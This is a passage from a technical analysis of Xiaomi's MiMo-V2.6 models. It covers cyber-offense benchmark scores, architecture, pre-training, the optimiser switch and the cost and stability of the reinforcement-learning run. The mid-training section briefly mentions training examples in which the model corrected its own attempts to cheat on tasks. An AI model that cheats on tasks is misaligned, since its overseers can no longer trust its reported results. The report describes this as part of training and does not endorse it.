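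Xiaomi's version takes the task description from the original record of the flaw and checks the answer against that record. It also gives the model a runnable copy of the program, which the original benchmark withholds. Correcting the grader makes the scores more accurate, but the clearer descriptions and runnable program probably make the tasks easier. Pro's score is therefore not comparable with published scores on the original CyberGym. Xiaomi gives no scores for closed models on the corrected version, so the only useful comparison is with V2.5-Pro, which scored 40%.

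Government tests indirectly check some of the other figures. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart of results on ExploitBench. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, which the article does not name.

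If those overall scores are the ExploitBench results, they agree well with Xiaomi's table, in which the three closed models average 75.5%. They would also put Pro, at 47.9%, clearly ahead of Kimi K3 but far behind the closed models. However, the institutes may have given the models different tools or a different amount of time than Xiaomi did. They also do not appear to have published a similar test of MiMo-V2.6, so the agreement supports Xiaomi's figures for its rivals more than its figure for Pro.

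AISI has also tested two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It measured individual security skills and whether a model could plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated network. None of the five benchmarks in Xiaomi's table covers that kind of attack. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), AISI estimated that the strongest open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. MiMo-V2.6 came out after that analysis, and Xiaomi's scores don't show how many months behind it is.

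Xiaomi's October announcement included one outside security result for Pro itself, a score of 56 on the Cyber Index, which ranked first among open-weight models. This is evidence that Pro was the strongest open model in security at the time, but the index mainly tests finding and repairing flaws, so it can't confirm Pro's scores for developing exploits.

### Test conditions

Xiaomi compared its models with rivals at their highest reasoning setting, so it didn't make Pro look better by limiting how long the others could think. But its choice of rivals favored Pro. Xiaomi's table omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were already available at the release and led the Intelligence Index. Both solved more than half of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks when Artificial Analysis tested them, compared with the 34.9% that Xiaomi reports for Pro. The table also omits Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and every other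 open-weight model from another company, so readers can use it to compare Pro with some strong closed models but can't tell from it whether Pro was the best open one.

It is also unclear who ran all the tests. The three rivals' scores on DeepSWE are whole numbers, while Pro's and Flash's are not. Xiaomi may have copied the rivals' scores from a published ranking that rounds them. If so, the models may have worked in different harnesses or under different limits, and a difference of one or two points would mean very little.

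新智元 notes that DeepSWE's tasks were not part of the training, but Xiaomi tracked the models' scores on DeepSWE and AutomationBench throughout the reinforcement-learning run and could have used them to steer the training. Xiaomi did not plot progress on ProgramBench or JobBench, and Pro more than doubled V2.5-Pro's score on both, so its improvement extends beyond the benchmarks that Xiaomi is known to have tracked.

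Three of the 17 benchmarks are Xiaomi's own: MiMo Code Bench, MiMo Cyber Bench and MiMo Visual Coding. Outsiders can't rerun them, inspect their tasks or check how closely they resemble the training. Xiaomi doesn't seem to have designed them simply to put its own models first, since Opus 5 leads the coding test and GPT-5.6 Sol leads the visual one. The security test is harder to interpret because V2.5-Pro scored zero on it despite reaching 40% on the corrected CyberGym. The tasks may be much harder, or the older model may not have been able to work properly in the test's software.

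Even on public benchmarks, the models that people can download may score slightly differently from Xiaomi's table. The table gives scores after a final round of distillation, but the large models in the *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face are called MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL and MiMo-V2.6-Flash-RL. The names suggest they could be the versions from the end of reinforcement learning, before that final round. On DeepSWE, Pro scored 72.6% before the round and 71.9% after it, while Flash rose from 65.7% to 67.9%. Anyone who reruns the tests would need to know which version they have before treating a difference of this size as a failure to reproduce Xiaomi's results.

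## How the models are built and pre-trained

MiMo-V2.6-Pro has almost the same architecture as its predecessor, V2.5-Pro. Xiaomi developed the basic design for V2-Flash in 2025. V2-Pro already had a context window of one million tokens in March 2026, according to Xiaomi's release log. V2.6 adds image and audio encoders to Pro and includes a faster method of generating text as standard. The other changes are in training, where Xiaomi switched to a different optimiser and prepared the models to run at 4-bit precision.

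| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 42 billion | 15 billion |
| Layers | 70 | 48 |
| Layers limited to nearby tokens | 60 | 39 |
| Layers with access to the whole context | 10 | 9 |
| Experts in each mixture-of-experts layer | 384 | 256 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 8 |
| Text pre-training | 27 trillion tokens | 26 trillion tokens |
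| Multimodal pre-training | 3 trillion tokens | 22 trillion tokens |

### From input to output

The model first turns every input into lists of numbers, each 6,144 long in Pro and 4,096 long in Flash. For text, it looks up a list for each token. For images, video and sound, separate encoders produce the lists, and small networks called projectors convert them to the right length. The results form one sequence, so the same context can include a question, a screenshot and a recording.

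This sequence then passes through the layers of the main network. Each layer has an attention step, which gathers information from other positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. In every layer but the first, the feed-forward step is a mixture of experts, a set of parallel sub-networks from which a small component called the router picks 8 for each token. Xiaomi froze the router during reinforcement learning. To make early learning more stable, Xiaomi gave the first layer a single feed-forward network that processes every token.

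Nearly all of Pro's parameters are in the experts. Xiaomi's model card for V2.5-Pro gives each expert an inner width of 2,048. If the experts have the usual three matrices, each contains

3 × 6,144 × 2,048 ≈ 37.7 million parameters

and 384 experts in each of 69 layers add up to 1.0 trillion. A token passes through only 8 experts per layer, or about 21 billion parameters in total. That is half of the 42 billion active parameters, and most of the rest belong to the attention steps.

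After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next text token, picks one and adds it to the sequence.

### Hybrid attention

In the attention step, the model compares each token with earlier ones and draws most heavily on those that seem relevant. To avoid recomputing everything for each new token, it stores numbers for the earlier tokens in every layer, in a store called the KV cache. In an ordinary design, this cache grows with the text in every layer, so very long contexts take a lot of memory.

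Most layers in MiMo-V2.6 use sliding-window attention instead, which covers only the nearest 128 tokens, or about 100 words. The remaining layers use global attention, which covers everything so far. Pro has six local layers for each global one. At one million tokens, it has to store:

- 10 global layers × 1,000,000 tokens = 10,000,000 layer-positions
- 60 local layers × 128 tokens = 7,680 layer-positions

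If all 70 layers were global, the cache for a million-token conversation would hold 70 million layer-positions. The hybrid design needs only a seventh of that memory. Each layer-position in Pro holds 2,560 numbers at two bytes each, so the cache takes about 51 gigabytes instead of 358. The saving is smaller for short texts; at 1,000 tokens, Pro stores a quarter of what an all-global model would.

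Leiphone's *深度拆解 MiMo-V2.6* (2026) argues that this design suits agents, because the next step usually depends on the code at hand and the last few tool results. But a single tool result is often longer than the 128-token local window. Each additional local layer in a row extends the reach by up to 127 tokens, so six of them cover only about 760. Anything older, including much of the agent's recent work, has to come through the ten global layers.

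The danger is that the model misses connections between distant parts of the text. Earlier research had found that very small windows can seriously harm performance, especially on long texts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports a test of this on a 32-billion-parameter model without experts. With a window of 128 tokens, the model did worse than an all-global version on most general benchmarks. It scored 54.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 57.3 for the all-global version.

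Adding an attention sink fixed this. Normally the weights that an attention head (one of the parallel comparisons within a layer) gives to the tokens must sum to one, so it has to draw on something even when nothing in its window is useful. The sink is a learned number that adds a term to the denominator:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / (exp(sink) + sum of exp(score) over all tokens in the window)

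If all 128 tokens have a score of 0 and the sink is 7, the weights sum to 128 / (1,097 + 128), or about 10%, so the head contributes very little. With sinks, the MMLU score rose to 58.3, slightly above the all-global version's.

The team also compared window sizes on four long-context benchmarks:

| Benchmark | All layers global | Window of 128 | Window of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Infinite | 12.3 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
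| NoLiMa | 49.7 | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| RULER-32k | 89.4 | 89.4 | 84.7 |
| MRCR | 32.5 | 34.4 | 19.6 |

The smaller window did at least as well as global attention on all four, while the larger one did much worse on two. Xiaomi hypothesizes that a tiny window forces the local layers to handle only nearby text and leave everything distant to the global layers, whereas with 512 tokens the local layers take on some of the long-range work and do it badly. This is plausible, but a bad training run could produce the same pattern. The experiment also stopped at a context of 32,000 tokens, a small fraction of what V2.6 offers.

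V2-Flash's base model found 99.3% of the facts hidden in a text of 32,000 tokens and 96.7% at 256,000 tokens. It had more trouble with reasoning, and its score on GSM-Infinite fell from 37.7 at 16,000 tokens to 29.0 at 128,000. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which saves memory in a different way, fell from 50.4 to 25.7 over the same range.

The best evidence at a million tokens comes from Xiaomi's results for V2.5-Pro on GraphWalks. This benchmark fills the prompt with a network of linked nodes and asks the model to find the nodes that link directly to a given one, or those a certain number of steps away. V2.5-Pro's score fell from 0.92 at 512,000 tokens to 0.62 at a million on direct links, and from 0.56 to 0.37 when it had to follow several steps. V2-Pro, which was about the same size and also had mostly local layers, scored zero on both tasks at a million tokens, so the improvement probably came from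 training.

Xiaomi's main table of V2.6 results doesn't include such a test. If V2.6-Pro behaves like its predecessor, it can take in a million tokens but will probably reason over them less well than over a shorter text.

### Images, video and sound

The image encoder, MiMo-ViT, divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each group of four, so one position in the main sequence covers 32 by 32 pixels. At full size, a screenshot of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would take up 1,024 positions. In video, each square also spans two frames.

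The encoder has 28 layers, 24 of them local. Xiaomi's earlier MiMo-VL-7B divided the picture into fixed windows, and its local layers could not pass information across the boundaries. MiMo-ViT instead uses overlapping windows that slide along the sequence of squares. When the squares are in row order, a square and the one directly below it are a whole row apart in the sequence, so they may not fall in the same window. Some layers therefore read the picture by column. V2.5's encoder has the same number of layers. According to the *MiMo-V2.5* model card, four row layers alternate with four column layers, and a global layer follows each set of eight.

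*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li et al., 2026) compared nine attention layouts in a similar 32-layer encoder. With sliding windows in row order, the encoder scored 38.8 on the paper's image tests. Attention sinks raised the score to 40.1, and adding column layers raised it to 40.4. The average benefit of column order was small, but it may matter more for particular kinds of picture.

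Xiaomi connected its image encoder, MiMo-ViT, to a small language model and trained the two together to produce the right text about an image, using more than four trillion image tokens. Many developers instead train image encoders to match pictures with their captions.

Sound takes a longer route:

- The encoder starts with a spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is at different pitches over time. It shortens this to 25 frames a second.
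- It describes each frame with 20 codes. The first gives a rough approximation, and each later code corrects some of the remaining error.
- A second encoder combines the 20 codes into one list of numbers per frame, then merges every four frames into one input for the main network.

This leaves 6.25 inputs a second. An hour of audio takes 22,500 positions, so about 44 hours would fit in the context window. If every code had its own position, one hour would take 1.8 million positions and wouldn't fit.

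### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally needs a full pass through the network for every token it writes. Much of the time in each pass is spent moving parameters from memory to the processor, so checking several tokens in one pass takes little longer than producing one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small network, the drafter, propose the next few tokens, which the main model then checks together.

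MiMo-V2.6's drafter has five layers and proposes seven tokens in one pass. If the main model accepts the first four and rejects the fifth, it replaces the fifth with its own token and discards the last two, so one pass of the main model produces five tokens. A poor drafter makes the model slower but doesn't reduce the quality of the text, because every drafted token still has to pass the main model's check.

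The drafter reads at most 1,024 positions of earlier context, so its work doesn't keep growing as the conversation gets longer. It can still benefit indirectly from older material, because it receives the main network's internal results, which draw on the whole context.

V2-Flash used an older method, multi-token prediction, in which three small modules proposed one token each. Xiaomi kept a version of it in V2.6's pre-training because learning to predict further ahead improves the main model. The new drafter follows a published method, DFlash, which Xiaomi had already used in the fast edition of V2.5-Pro. That edition's model card, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-FP4-DFlash*, reports an average accepted length of 6.3 tokens for web development, 4.3 for software repairs and 3.2 for ordinary conversation. The figure is probably highest for web development because web pages contain a lot of predictable code.

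Shorter drafts are sometimes better. *MiMo-V2.5 + DFlash speculative decoding on a 2× DGX Spark pair*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, explains that the V2.5 drafter works in blocks of eight, with seven proposed tokens and one token from the main model. During V2.6's reinforcement learning, Xiaomi used blocks of six because the processors were already busy with many rollouts, and checking extra tokens that would probably fail was a waste. The shorter blocks increased throughput by about 6%, and the accepted length was still 31.3% greater than with the older method.

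### Pre-training

In the multimodal stage, Xiaomi connected the encoders to the main network and trained everything together. This stage used 22 trillion of Flash's 48 trillion pre-training tokens but only 3 trillion of Pro's 30 trillion. The context window was 32,000 tokens at the start, and Xiaomi extended it to 256,000 partway through.

These token counts suggest that V2.6 reused earlier pre-training. Xiaomi trained V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens, the same number as in V2.6-Pro's text stage. It trained the 310-billion-parameter V2.5 on 48 trillion, the same total as V2.6-Flash. V2.6-Flash's text stage used 26 trillion tokens, which is also how many V2-Flash had been trained on just before Xiaomi extended its context. Most likely, V2.6-Pro is V2.5-Pro's text base model with three trillion tokens of multimodal training added, and V2.6-Flash has the same base model as V2.5. This would have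 saved Xiaomi most of the cost of pre-training.

Flash was trained on seven times as much multimodal data as Pro, but the smaller amount doesn't seem to have hurt Pro's performance. On Xiaomi's own visual design benchmark, Pro scored 72.3 and Flash 71.5. That benchmark mostly measures whether a model can build good-looking pages, so it is weak evidence of how well either model understands photographs or speech.

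Pro still needed more computation than Flash. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations for Pro and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for Flash.

### Mid-training and the change of optimiser

In mid-training, Xiaomi used agent trajectories from coding, office work, visual tasks and research, and added examples in which MiMo corrected its own attempts to cheat. Xiaomi did most of the computation before extending the context window to a million tokens.

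Xiaomi also changed the optimiser during mid-training. The optimiser is the procedure that sets how far each parameter moves after a batch of training examples. For pre-training, Xiaomi had used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. But in early reinforcement-learning experiments, AdamW used larger batches less and less efficiently. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of which way to move, but beyond some size the extra accuracy brings little benefit. This was a major problem because Xiaomi was planning batches of about 25,000 rollouts.

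Other researchers had found that an optimiser called Muon works better with large batches. It treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. A proposed change to a matrix can be strong in a few directions and weak in the others, and Muon makes these strengths about equal. For example, if the change has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon gives both a strength of 1, so the weaker direction contributes more to learning.

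Muon has a weakness of its own. During training, the matrices can grow until they amplify some inputs too much, which can make training unstable. The standard remedy, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, but this can slow learning. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, looked for the source of the growth. They split a matrix's maximum amplification into two factors:

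(maximum amplification)² = (length of the longest row)² × (alignment of the rows)

If the rows are at right angles to one another, the alignment factor is 1 and the longest row alone sets the maximum. In a model with 500 million parameters, the longest row grew in step with the amplification, while the alignment factor levelled off early. When the researchers fixed the length of every row, the steady growth disappeared.

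The Muown optimiser therefore handles the two parts separately, applying Muon to the directions of the rows and a version of Adam to their lengths. In tests on models from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters, it gave better predictions than Muon or AdamW and was less sensitive to its settings.

Xiaomi used Muown for the main weight matrices and kept AdamW for the router and the parts that convert tokens to numbers and back. Pro is almost 400 times as large as the largest model in the Muown tests, and none of those tests switched optimisers partway through training. Other researchers had warned that switching from Adam to Muon after pre-training can make a model worse. The *MiMo-V2.6* report mentions no sudden jump in error during mid-training, so the switch at least caused no obvious instability. To show that the switch helped, Xiaomi would need to compare this run with one that stayed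 with AdamW.

### Training for 4-bit precision

Xiaomi also used mid-training to prepare the models for a more compact number format, MXFP4. MXFP4 stores each parameter in 4 bits and adds a shared 8-bit scale for every 32 parameters, for an average of 4.25 bits per parameter. Pro's trillion expert parameters would take up about 530 gigabytes, compared with 1,000 in the 8-bit format Xiaomi used for V2.5-Pro. The model also runs faster because there is less data to move.

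Rounding a finished model this coarsely can make it perform worse, so Xiaomi rounded the parameters during training, and the model learned to work with the rounded values. Xiaomi also kept a precise copy of the parameters for the training updates.

Xiaomi had tried the same approach on the fast edition of V2.5-Pro, using 4-bit numbers only for the experts because using them for the whole model tended to hurt complex reasoning and coding. Xiaomi reported that the 4-bit version scored 58.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, up from 57.2, and 77.4 on the related SWE-bench Verified, down from 78.9. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model better at programming, so the gain is probably chance, and the loss could be too.

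Xiaomi offered 4-bit precision as an option for faster service in V2.5-Pro, and made it part of reinforcement learning in V2.6. The experts ran at 4 bits while the model generated rollouts. After every update, Xiaomi rounded the experts in the training software the same way, so both copies of the model had identical expert weights.

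## The reinforcement-learning run: scale, cost and stability

Xiaomi trained Pro and Flash in two parallel runs of the same design, each 30 steps long. Each step used more than 25,000 attempts at tasks to update the model's parameters. About two-thirds of the tasks were coding, and the rest were mostly office work, design and security.

### One training step

A step used 1,568 prompts, each with an environment to work in and a way of scoring the result. The model attempted every task 16 times:

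1,568 × 16 = 25,088 rollouts

According to the *MiMo-V2.6* report, each step covered 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per rollout. The live training page showed fewer early in the run. 爱范儿 reported 25.1 billion tokens for Pro's first 12 steps, or 2.1 billion per step, which fits the "about 2B" that Luo gave that day. Rollouts grew longer during training, which probably explains part of the difference, but the page's and the report's figures may also include different tokens.

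Tests, fixed rules or a grading model scored each finished rollout. Xiaomi discarded groups whose 16 rollouts gave the model nothing to learn from, and kept generating until it had 1,568 usable ones. The training software then calculated one update from all of them, and the updated model produced the next rollouts.

The random error of an update shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so with 1,568 it is about a quarter of what it would be with 98. A large batch also lets thousands of GPUs work on separate rollouts at once, so adding GPUs makes each step faster. But the same money pays for fewer updates. Xiaomi reports no run with smaller batches and more steps at equal cost, so 30 very large steps may not have been the best use of the budget.

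### How the group average guides the update

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The usual method before it trained a second model to predict how well an attempt would go, and reinforced attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO needs no second model because it uses the group's average score as the prediction. The advantage of rollout i is its score minus that average:

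Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average R of the group)

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass their tests and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If only one rollout passes, its advantage is +0.94. If 15 pass, each gets +0.06 and the single failure gets −0.94. A rollout therefore has more influence when its outcome is rarer. Xiaomi also adjusted these advantages for the quality and length of the solutions.

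If all 16 rollouts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason to make many attempts at each task. When a model solves a task 90% of the time, a group of 4 attempts has a 66% chance of all succeeding or all failing, while a group of 16 has a 19% chance. 新智元 calls 16 the best balance between cost and signal quality, but Xiaomi doesn't report tests of other group sizes.

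The advantages enter the formula that the training tries to minimise, called the loss:

L(θ) = −E[ (1 / Σᵢ|oᵢ|) × Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ Mᵢₜ Aᵢ log π_θ(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- q is a prompt from any of the task datasets, and oᵢ is one of the 16 rollouts that an earlier version of the model generated from it.
- |oᵢ| is the length of the rollout in tokens.
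- oᵢₜ is the token at position t, and oᵢ,<ₜ is everything before it in the rollout.
- π_θ is the probability that the current model gives to that token, given the prompt and the preceding text.
- Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage.
- rᵢₜ, the importance ratio, corrects for changes to the model since it wrote the token.
- Mᵢₜ, the mask, is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it doesn't.
- Σᵢ and Σₜ add up the rollouts in the group and the tokens in each rollout, and E averages the result over prompts.

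Lowering the loss makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage at first, so a useless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the fault. The method relies on useless steps also appearing in failed attempts, so that their effects roughly cancel over many rollouts.

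The importance ratio is the current model's probability for a token divided by the probability the rollout model gave it when generating it. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. Very large or small ratios would make the update unreliable, so the mask drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range, initially 0.2 to 5.

Xiaomi adjusted this range during the run based on the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. A model with too little entropy keeps repeating the same approach and stops finding new solutions, while too much makes its output erratic. The range had separate limits for tokens with positive and negative advantages. When entropy was too low, Xiaomi widened the range for positive advantages and narrowed it for negative ones, and it did the reverse when entropy was too high.

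Dividing by Σᵢ|oᵢ| gives each prompt equal weight. Without it, a prompt whose 16 rollouts contain four million tokens would count four times as much as one whose rollouts contain one million. Xiaomi found that equal weighting kept rollouts from growing too quickly.

### What the run cost

Thirty steps of 25,088 rollouts make 752,640 rollouts for each model. 新智元 gives the cost as about $2.62 million for Pro and $0.85 million for Flash, and the technical report rounds these to $2.6 million and $0.9 million. A Pro rollout therefore cost about $3.48:

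| Part of the work | Share of Pro's cost | Cost per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 43.8% | $1.52 |
| Training on them | 43.5% | $1.51 |
| Grading them | 12.7% | $0.44 |

These amounts include the cost of the discarded groups, because the figure of 752,640 covers only the rollouts used for training. A Flash rollout cost about $1.13. A Pro rollout cost about three times as much, which is close to the ratio of the two models' active parameters.

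中国宁波网 reported that by the afternoon of 17 September, Pro had trained for 43 hours at a cost of $890,000, or about $20,700 an hour, and Flash for 38 hours at a cost of $397,000, or about $10,400 an hour. At those rates, the full runs would have taken a little over five days for Pro and a little under three and a half days for Flash, which is consistent with 新智元's report that both finished in less than six days.

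The dollar totals depend on the price assumed for computing time. 新智元 reports that Xiaomi used 4,000 GPUs, while the technical report mentions only "thousands". The combined cost of the two runs works out at almost $8 per GPU-hour if they shared 4,000 GPUs, and Pro's cost at about $5 per GPU-hour if it alone had 4,000. Xiaomi's actual expenses could be quite different, especially if it owns the machines.

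The totals also cover only a small part of the models' development cost. They leave out pre-training, which used about 300 times as many tokens as Pro's reinforcement learning, although each RL token costs more because the model has to generate the rollout before it can train on it. They also leave out mid-training, the later distillation, task creation and staff salaries.

The $2.62 million also excludes earlier experiments, which may have been expensive. For example, Xiaomi ran at least 20 steps of Pro with a different router setting. If those steps were as large as the ones in the final run, they probably cost more than a million dollars. A laboratory would need far more than $2.62 million to repeat the work unless it started from Xiaomi's models and methods.

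### How much the models improved

Pro's score on DeepSWE, the benchmark of long software development tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6% during the run, and Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. Each model failed about a third fewer tasks at the end than at the start. The scores are averages of three attempts per task.

The live page makes it possible to check the middle of the run as well. It showed the mix of tasks in each batch, though under coded names such as "code/dataset-4qn", so outsiders could see the proportions but not the tasks. It also showed rollout lengths and some benchmark results. 新智元 quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it one of the coolest public resources on large-scale reinforcement learning. The figures that 爱范儿 copied from the page on 17 September fit between the start and end points:

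| Model and stage | Rollouts so far | Cost so far | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro at the start | 0 | $0 | 58.4% |
| Pro at step 12 | 301,000 | $0.81 million | 63.7% |
| Pro at step 30 | 753,000 | $2.62 million | 72.6% |
| Flash at the start | 0 | $0 | 48.7% |
| Flash at step 17 | 426,000 | $0.35 million | 60.8% |
| Flash at step 30 | 753,000 | $0.85 million | 65.7% |

Flash gained 0.71 points per step up to step 17 and 0.38 after that. Pro's rate was roughly steady, at 0.44 points per step at first and 0.49 later.

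Both models gained less per dollar as training went on, because later steps cost more. Pro's first 12 steps cost $67,000 each and the remaining 18 about $101,000 each. Flash's cost per step rose from $21,000 to $38,000. Longer rollouts probably account for much of the increase, and time lost to interruptions may have added to it. Pro's gain per $100,000 fell from 0.66 points in the first part of the run to 0.49 in the second, and Flash's fell from 3.4 points to 1.0.

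These rates are rough. Scores moved up and down between checkpoints, and testing takes time, so the page may have paired a new step number with an earlier checkpoint's score. If Pro's 63.7% belonged to step 8, its early gains would have been faster than its later ones. A percentage score must also level off eventually, since the easiest failures tend to disappear first. Most likely, Flash was nearing the limit of how much this mix of tasks could improve its DeepSWE score and Pro still had room to improve, but only a longer run could confirm this.

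The models also used more tokens as their scores rose, so some of the improvement may come from working longer on each task rather than working better. Users who pay by the token would pay more for that part of the improvement.

Average scores on the training tasks rose too, but much less. Pro's average went from about 0.55 to 0.58 in the first 12 steps, and Flash's from 0.52 to 0.57 in the first 17. 新智元 reports that over the whole run, the average pass rate rose by 12% for Pro and 25% for Flash, relative to their starting rates. These averages may understate the improvement, because Xiaomi discards a task's group of attempts when the model solves the task every time. If the averages cover only the groups it kept, they leave out many of the tasks the model has mastered.

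### Keeping the GPUs busy

Xiaomi trains the model asynchronously because some agent tasks take five minutes and others several hours. If every update had to wait for the slowest of 25,088 rollouts, most of the GPUs would be idle for much of the run. Instead, new rollouts start as others finish, and grading runs at the same time. Once enough groups are ready, the system pauses the unfinished rollouts, updates the model and resumes them with the new version.

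This technique, called partial rollout, requires extra computation after each update. The KV cache, the model's stored record of the conversation so far, was computed with the old parameters, so the new version has to process the whole conversation again before it can write another token. Large batches reduce this extra work by making updates less frequent.

A single rollout can also contain tokens from several versions of the model. Xiaomi set the permitted staleness at 4, so a rollout could lag up to four updates behind the current model, more than a tenth of a 30-step run. The importance ratio corrects for these differences at each token, using the probability recorded when the model wrote it.

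Asynchronous training can also distort the mix of tasks. MiniMax's *Forge Scalable Agent RL Framework and Algorithm* explains that a system taking whichever rollouts finish first trains mainly on short, easy tasks at the beginning and gets clusters of hard ones later. This shift can make training unstable. Taking rollouts strictly in order avoids the problem, but one slow task can delay all the rollouts behind it.

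In Xiaomi's run, the average number of generated tokens varied by a factor of 90 across 25 data sources, and the average working time varied by a factor of 66. Xiaomi built a scheduler, the Sample Mixer, that gives each source a fixed share of every batch and calculates how many rollouts must run at once to fill that share.

If half of a source's groups are unusable, it has to generate 200 per step to supply 100. If its rollouts take ten times as long as another source's, it also needs about ten times as many running at once. The Sample Mixer updates these estimates during training as the model gets better at some tasks and spends longer on others.

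To decide which source should start the next rollout, the Sample Mixer gives each one a weight:

w = α × B / r + (1 − α) × (B − A) / r

B is the number of groups the source should supply, A is the number it has already supplied for this batch, and r is the share of its groups that prove usable. If A exceeds B, the second term counts as zero. With α = 0, a source starts no new rollouts once it has filled its share, so it may have few under way when the next batch begins. With α = 1, the system doesn't account for which sources have fallen behind. Xiaomi set α to 0.5. In a simulation with six sources, this setting kept the number of running rollouts steadier than α = 0 and filled the batch more evenly than α = 1.

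When a run starts, no source has rollouts under way, so the first batch takes longer to collect, about 1.8 times as long as later ones in Xiaomi's measurements. Even when a slow source filled its share of that batch, it did so with its shortest rollouts, because those finished first. Xiaomi therefore reused stored rollouts from some slow sources in the first step after a start or restart, provided they came from a recent enough version of the model.

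Each batch also produced more data than one computer could hold, because an agent that keeps taking screenshots can accumulate gigabytes of images in a single rollout. Xiaomi spread the rollouts across many machines and gave the coordinating computer only their scores, their lengths and the addresses of the stored data. It also moved a rollout's KV cache out of GPU memory whenever the agent was waiting for a tool, to make room for rollouts that were generating text.

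### Making generation and training agree

Xiaomi generated rollouts with one program, SGLang, and trained the model with another, Megatron-LM. The two programs carry out the arithmetic differently, so they can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical parameters. The importance ratio then differs from 1, and the update corrects for a change in the model that didn't happen.

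The previous section described how Xiaomi gave both programs the same 4-bit expert weights. Two other measures deal with the differences that remained.

One concerns the choice of experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can make the training program pick a different one than the generation program did, and the token then passes through different parameters. Xiaomi used a method it calls Rollout Routing Replay, which records the experts each token used during the rollout and makes the training program use the same ones.

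The other concerns how the model picks tokens. During rollouts, it typically chose only among the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 97%, a method called top-p sampling. This leaves fewer than five candidates on average, and the program scales up their probabilities so that they sum to 1. A token with a probability of 60% in the full vocabulary would then have about 62%. If the training program used 60%, it would underestimate the token's probability by about 3%. This error is small but would go in the same direction for almost every token. Xiaomi therefore stored the list of candidates for each token and scaled the training probabilities in the same way.

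Xiaomi reports that both measures added very little to the running time. It gives no results from a run without them, so their contribution to the run's stability is unknown.

### Freezing the router

The router, which picks 8 of Pro's 384 experts for each token, caused a more serious problem. It has to spread tokens fairly evenly across the experts. Otherwise, GPUs that hold popular experts fall behind while the others sit idle, and unused experts waste memory.

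Xiaomi compared two Pro runs that differed only in whether training could change the router. The results are for one layer, the ninth:

| Measure | Trainable router, start | Trainable router, step 20 | Frozen router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in load between experts | 0.78 | 2.0 | about 0.7 |
| Load of the busiest expert, compared with the average | 6 times | 16 times | about 5.5 times |
| Nearly idle experts | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

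The variation in the first row is the standard deviation of the experts' loads divided by their average. An expert counts as nearly idle if it handles less than a tenth of the average load. With the trainable router, the number of nearly idle experts rose from about 2 to 84 of the 384. The average expert handles one token in 48, so the busiest one, at 16 times the average, handled a third of all tokens.

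To find the cause of the imbalance, Xiaomi took the model from step 20 and restored only the router parameters from before the run. The load became almost as even as at the start, and the benchmark results stayed the same. The changes to the router had caused the imbalance, and the experts were still sound.

The unchanged results also suggest that the imbalance had not yet made the model worse. Up to step 20, it mainly threatened the run's speed and reliability. The changes to the router had brought no measurable benefit either, so Xiaomi lost little by freezing it, and scores rose normally in the frozen run. Freezing might do more harm over a much longer run, because the model could not reassign its experts to suit new skills. The comparison doesn't show whether a milder remedy, such as a lower learning rate for the router, would have worked as well.

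### What interrupted the run

Both runs stopped several times. Xiaomi sorts the causes into four groups:

- **Infrastructure.** Most of these failures were memory errors in the GPUs. Flash also needed a restart between steps 15 and 16, when the system that ran its security tasks crashed. Pro needed one after step 14, when a network fault cut off the grader.
- **Rollouts.** The system estimated how much memory new rollouts would need from the length of finished ones. After a start, the short rollouts finished first, so the estimates were too low and memory ran out. Xiaomi improved the method, but the problem came back when one harness produced rollouts less than half as long as the others did on the same coding tasks.
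- **Training.** Some GPUs ran out of memory because too many tokens went to the experts they held. In one layer, a group of experts received more than 30 times the average load.
- **Coordination.** Late in Flash's run, the longer rollouts no longer fit in the ordinary memory of the machines that prepared them for training.

The training failures show the limits of freezing the router. Freezing it kept the load reasonably even across a whole batch, but the GPUs process a batch in small portions, and the load within a single portion can still be very uneven. Xiaomi divided the work differently among the GPUs to leave more memory for these peaks in load.

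The restarts caused the rollout failures, so one interruption could lead to another. Each idle hour of the Pro run cost more than $20,000.

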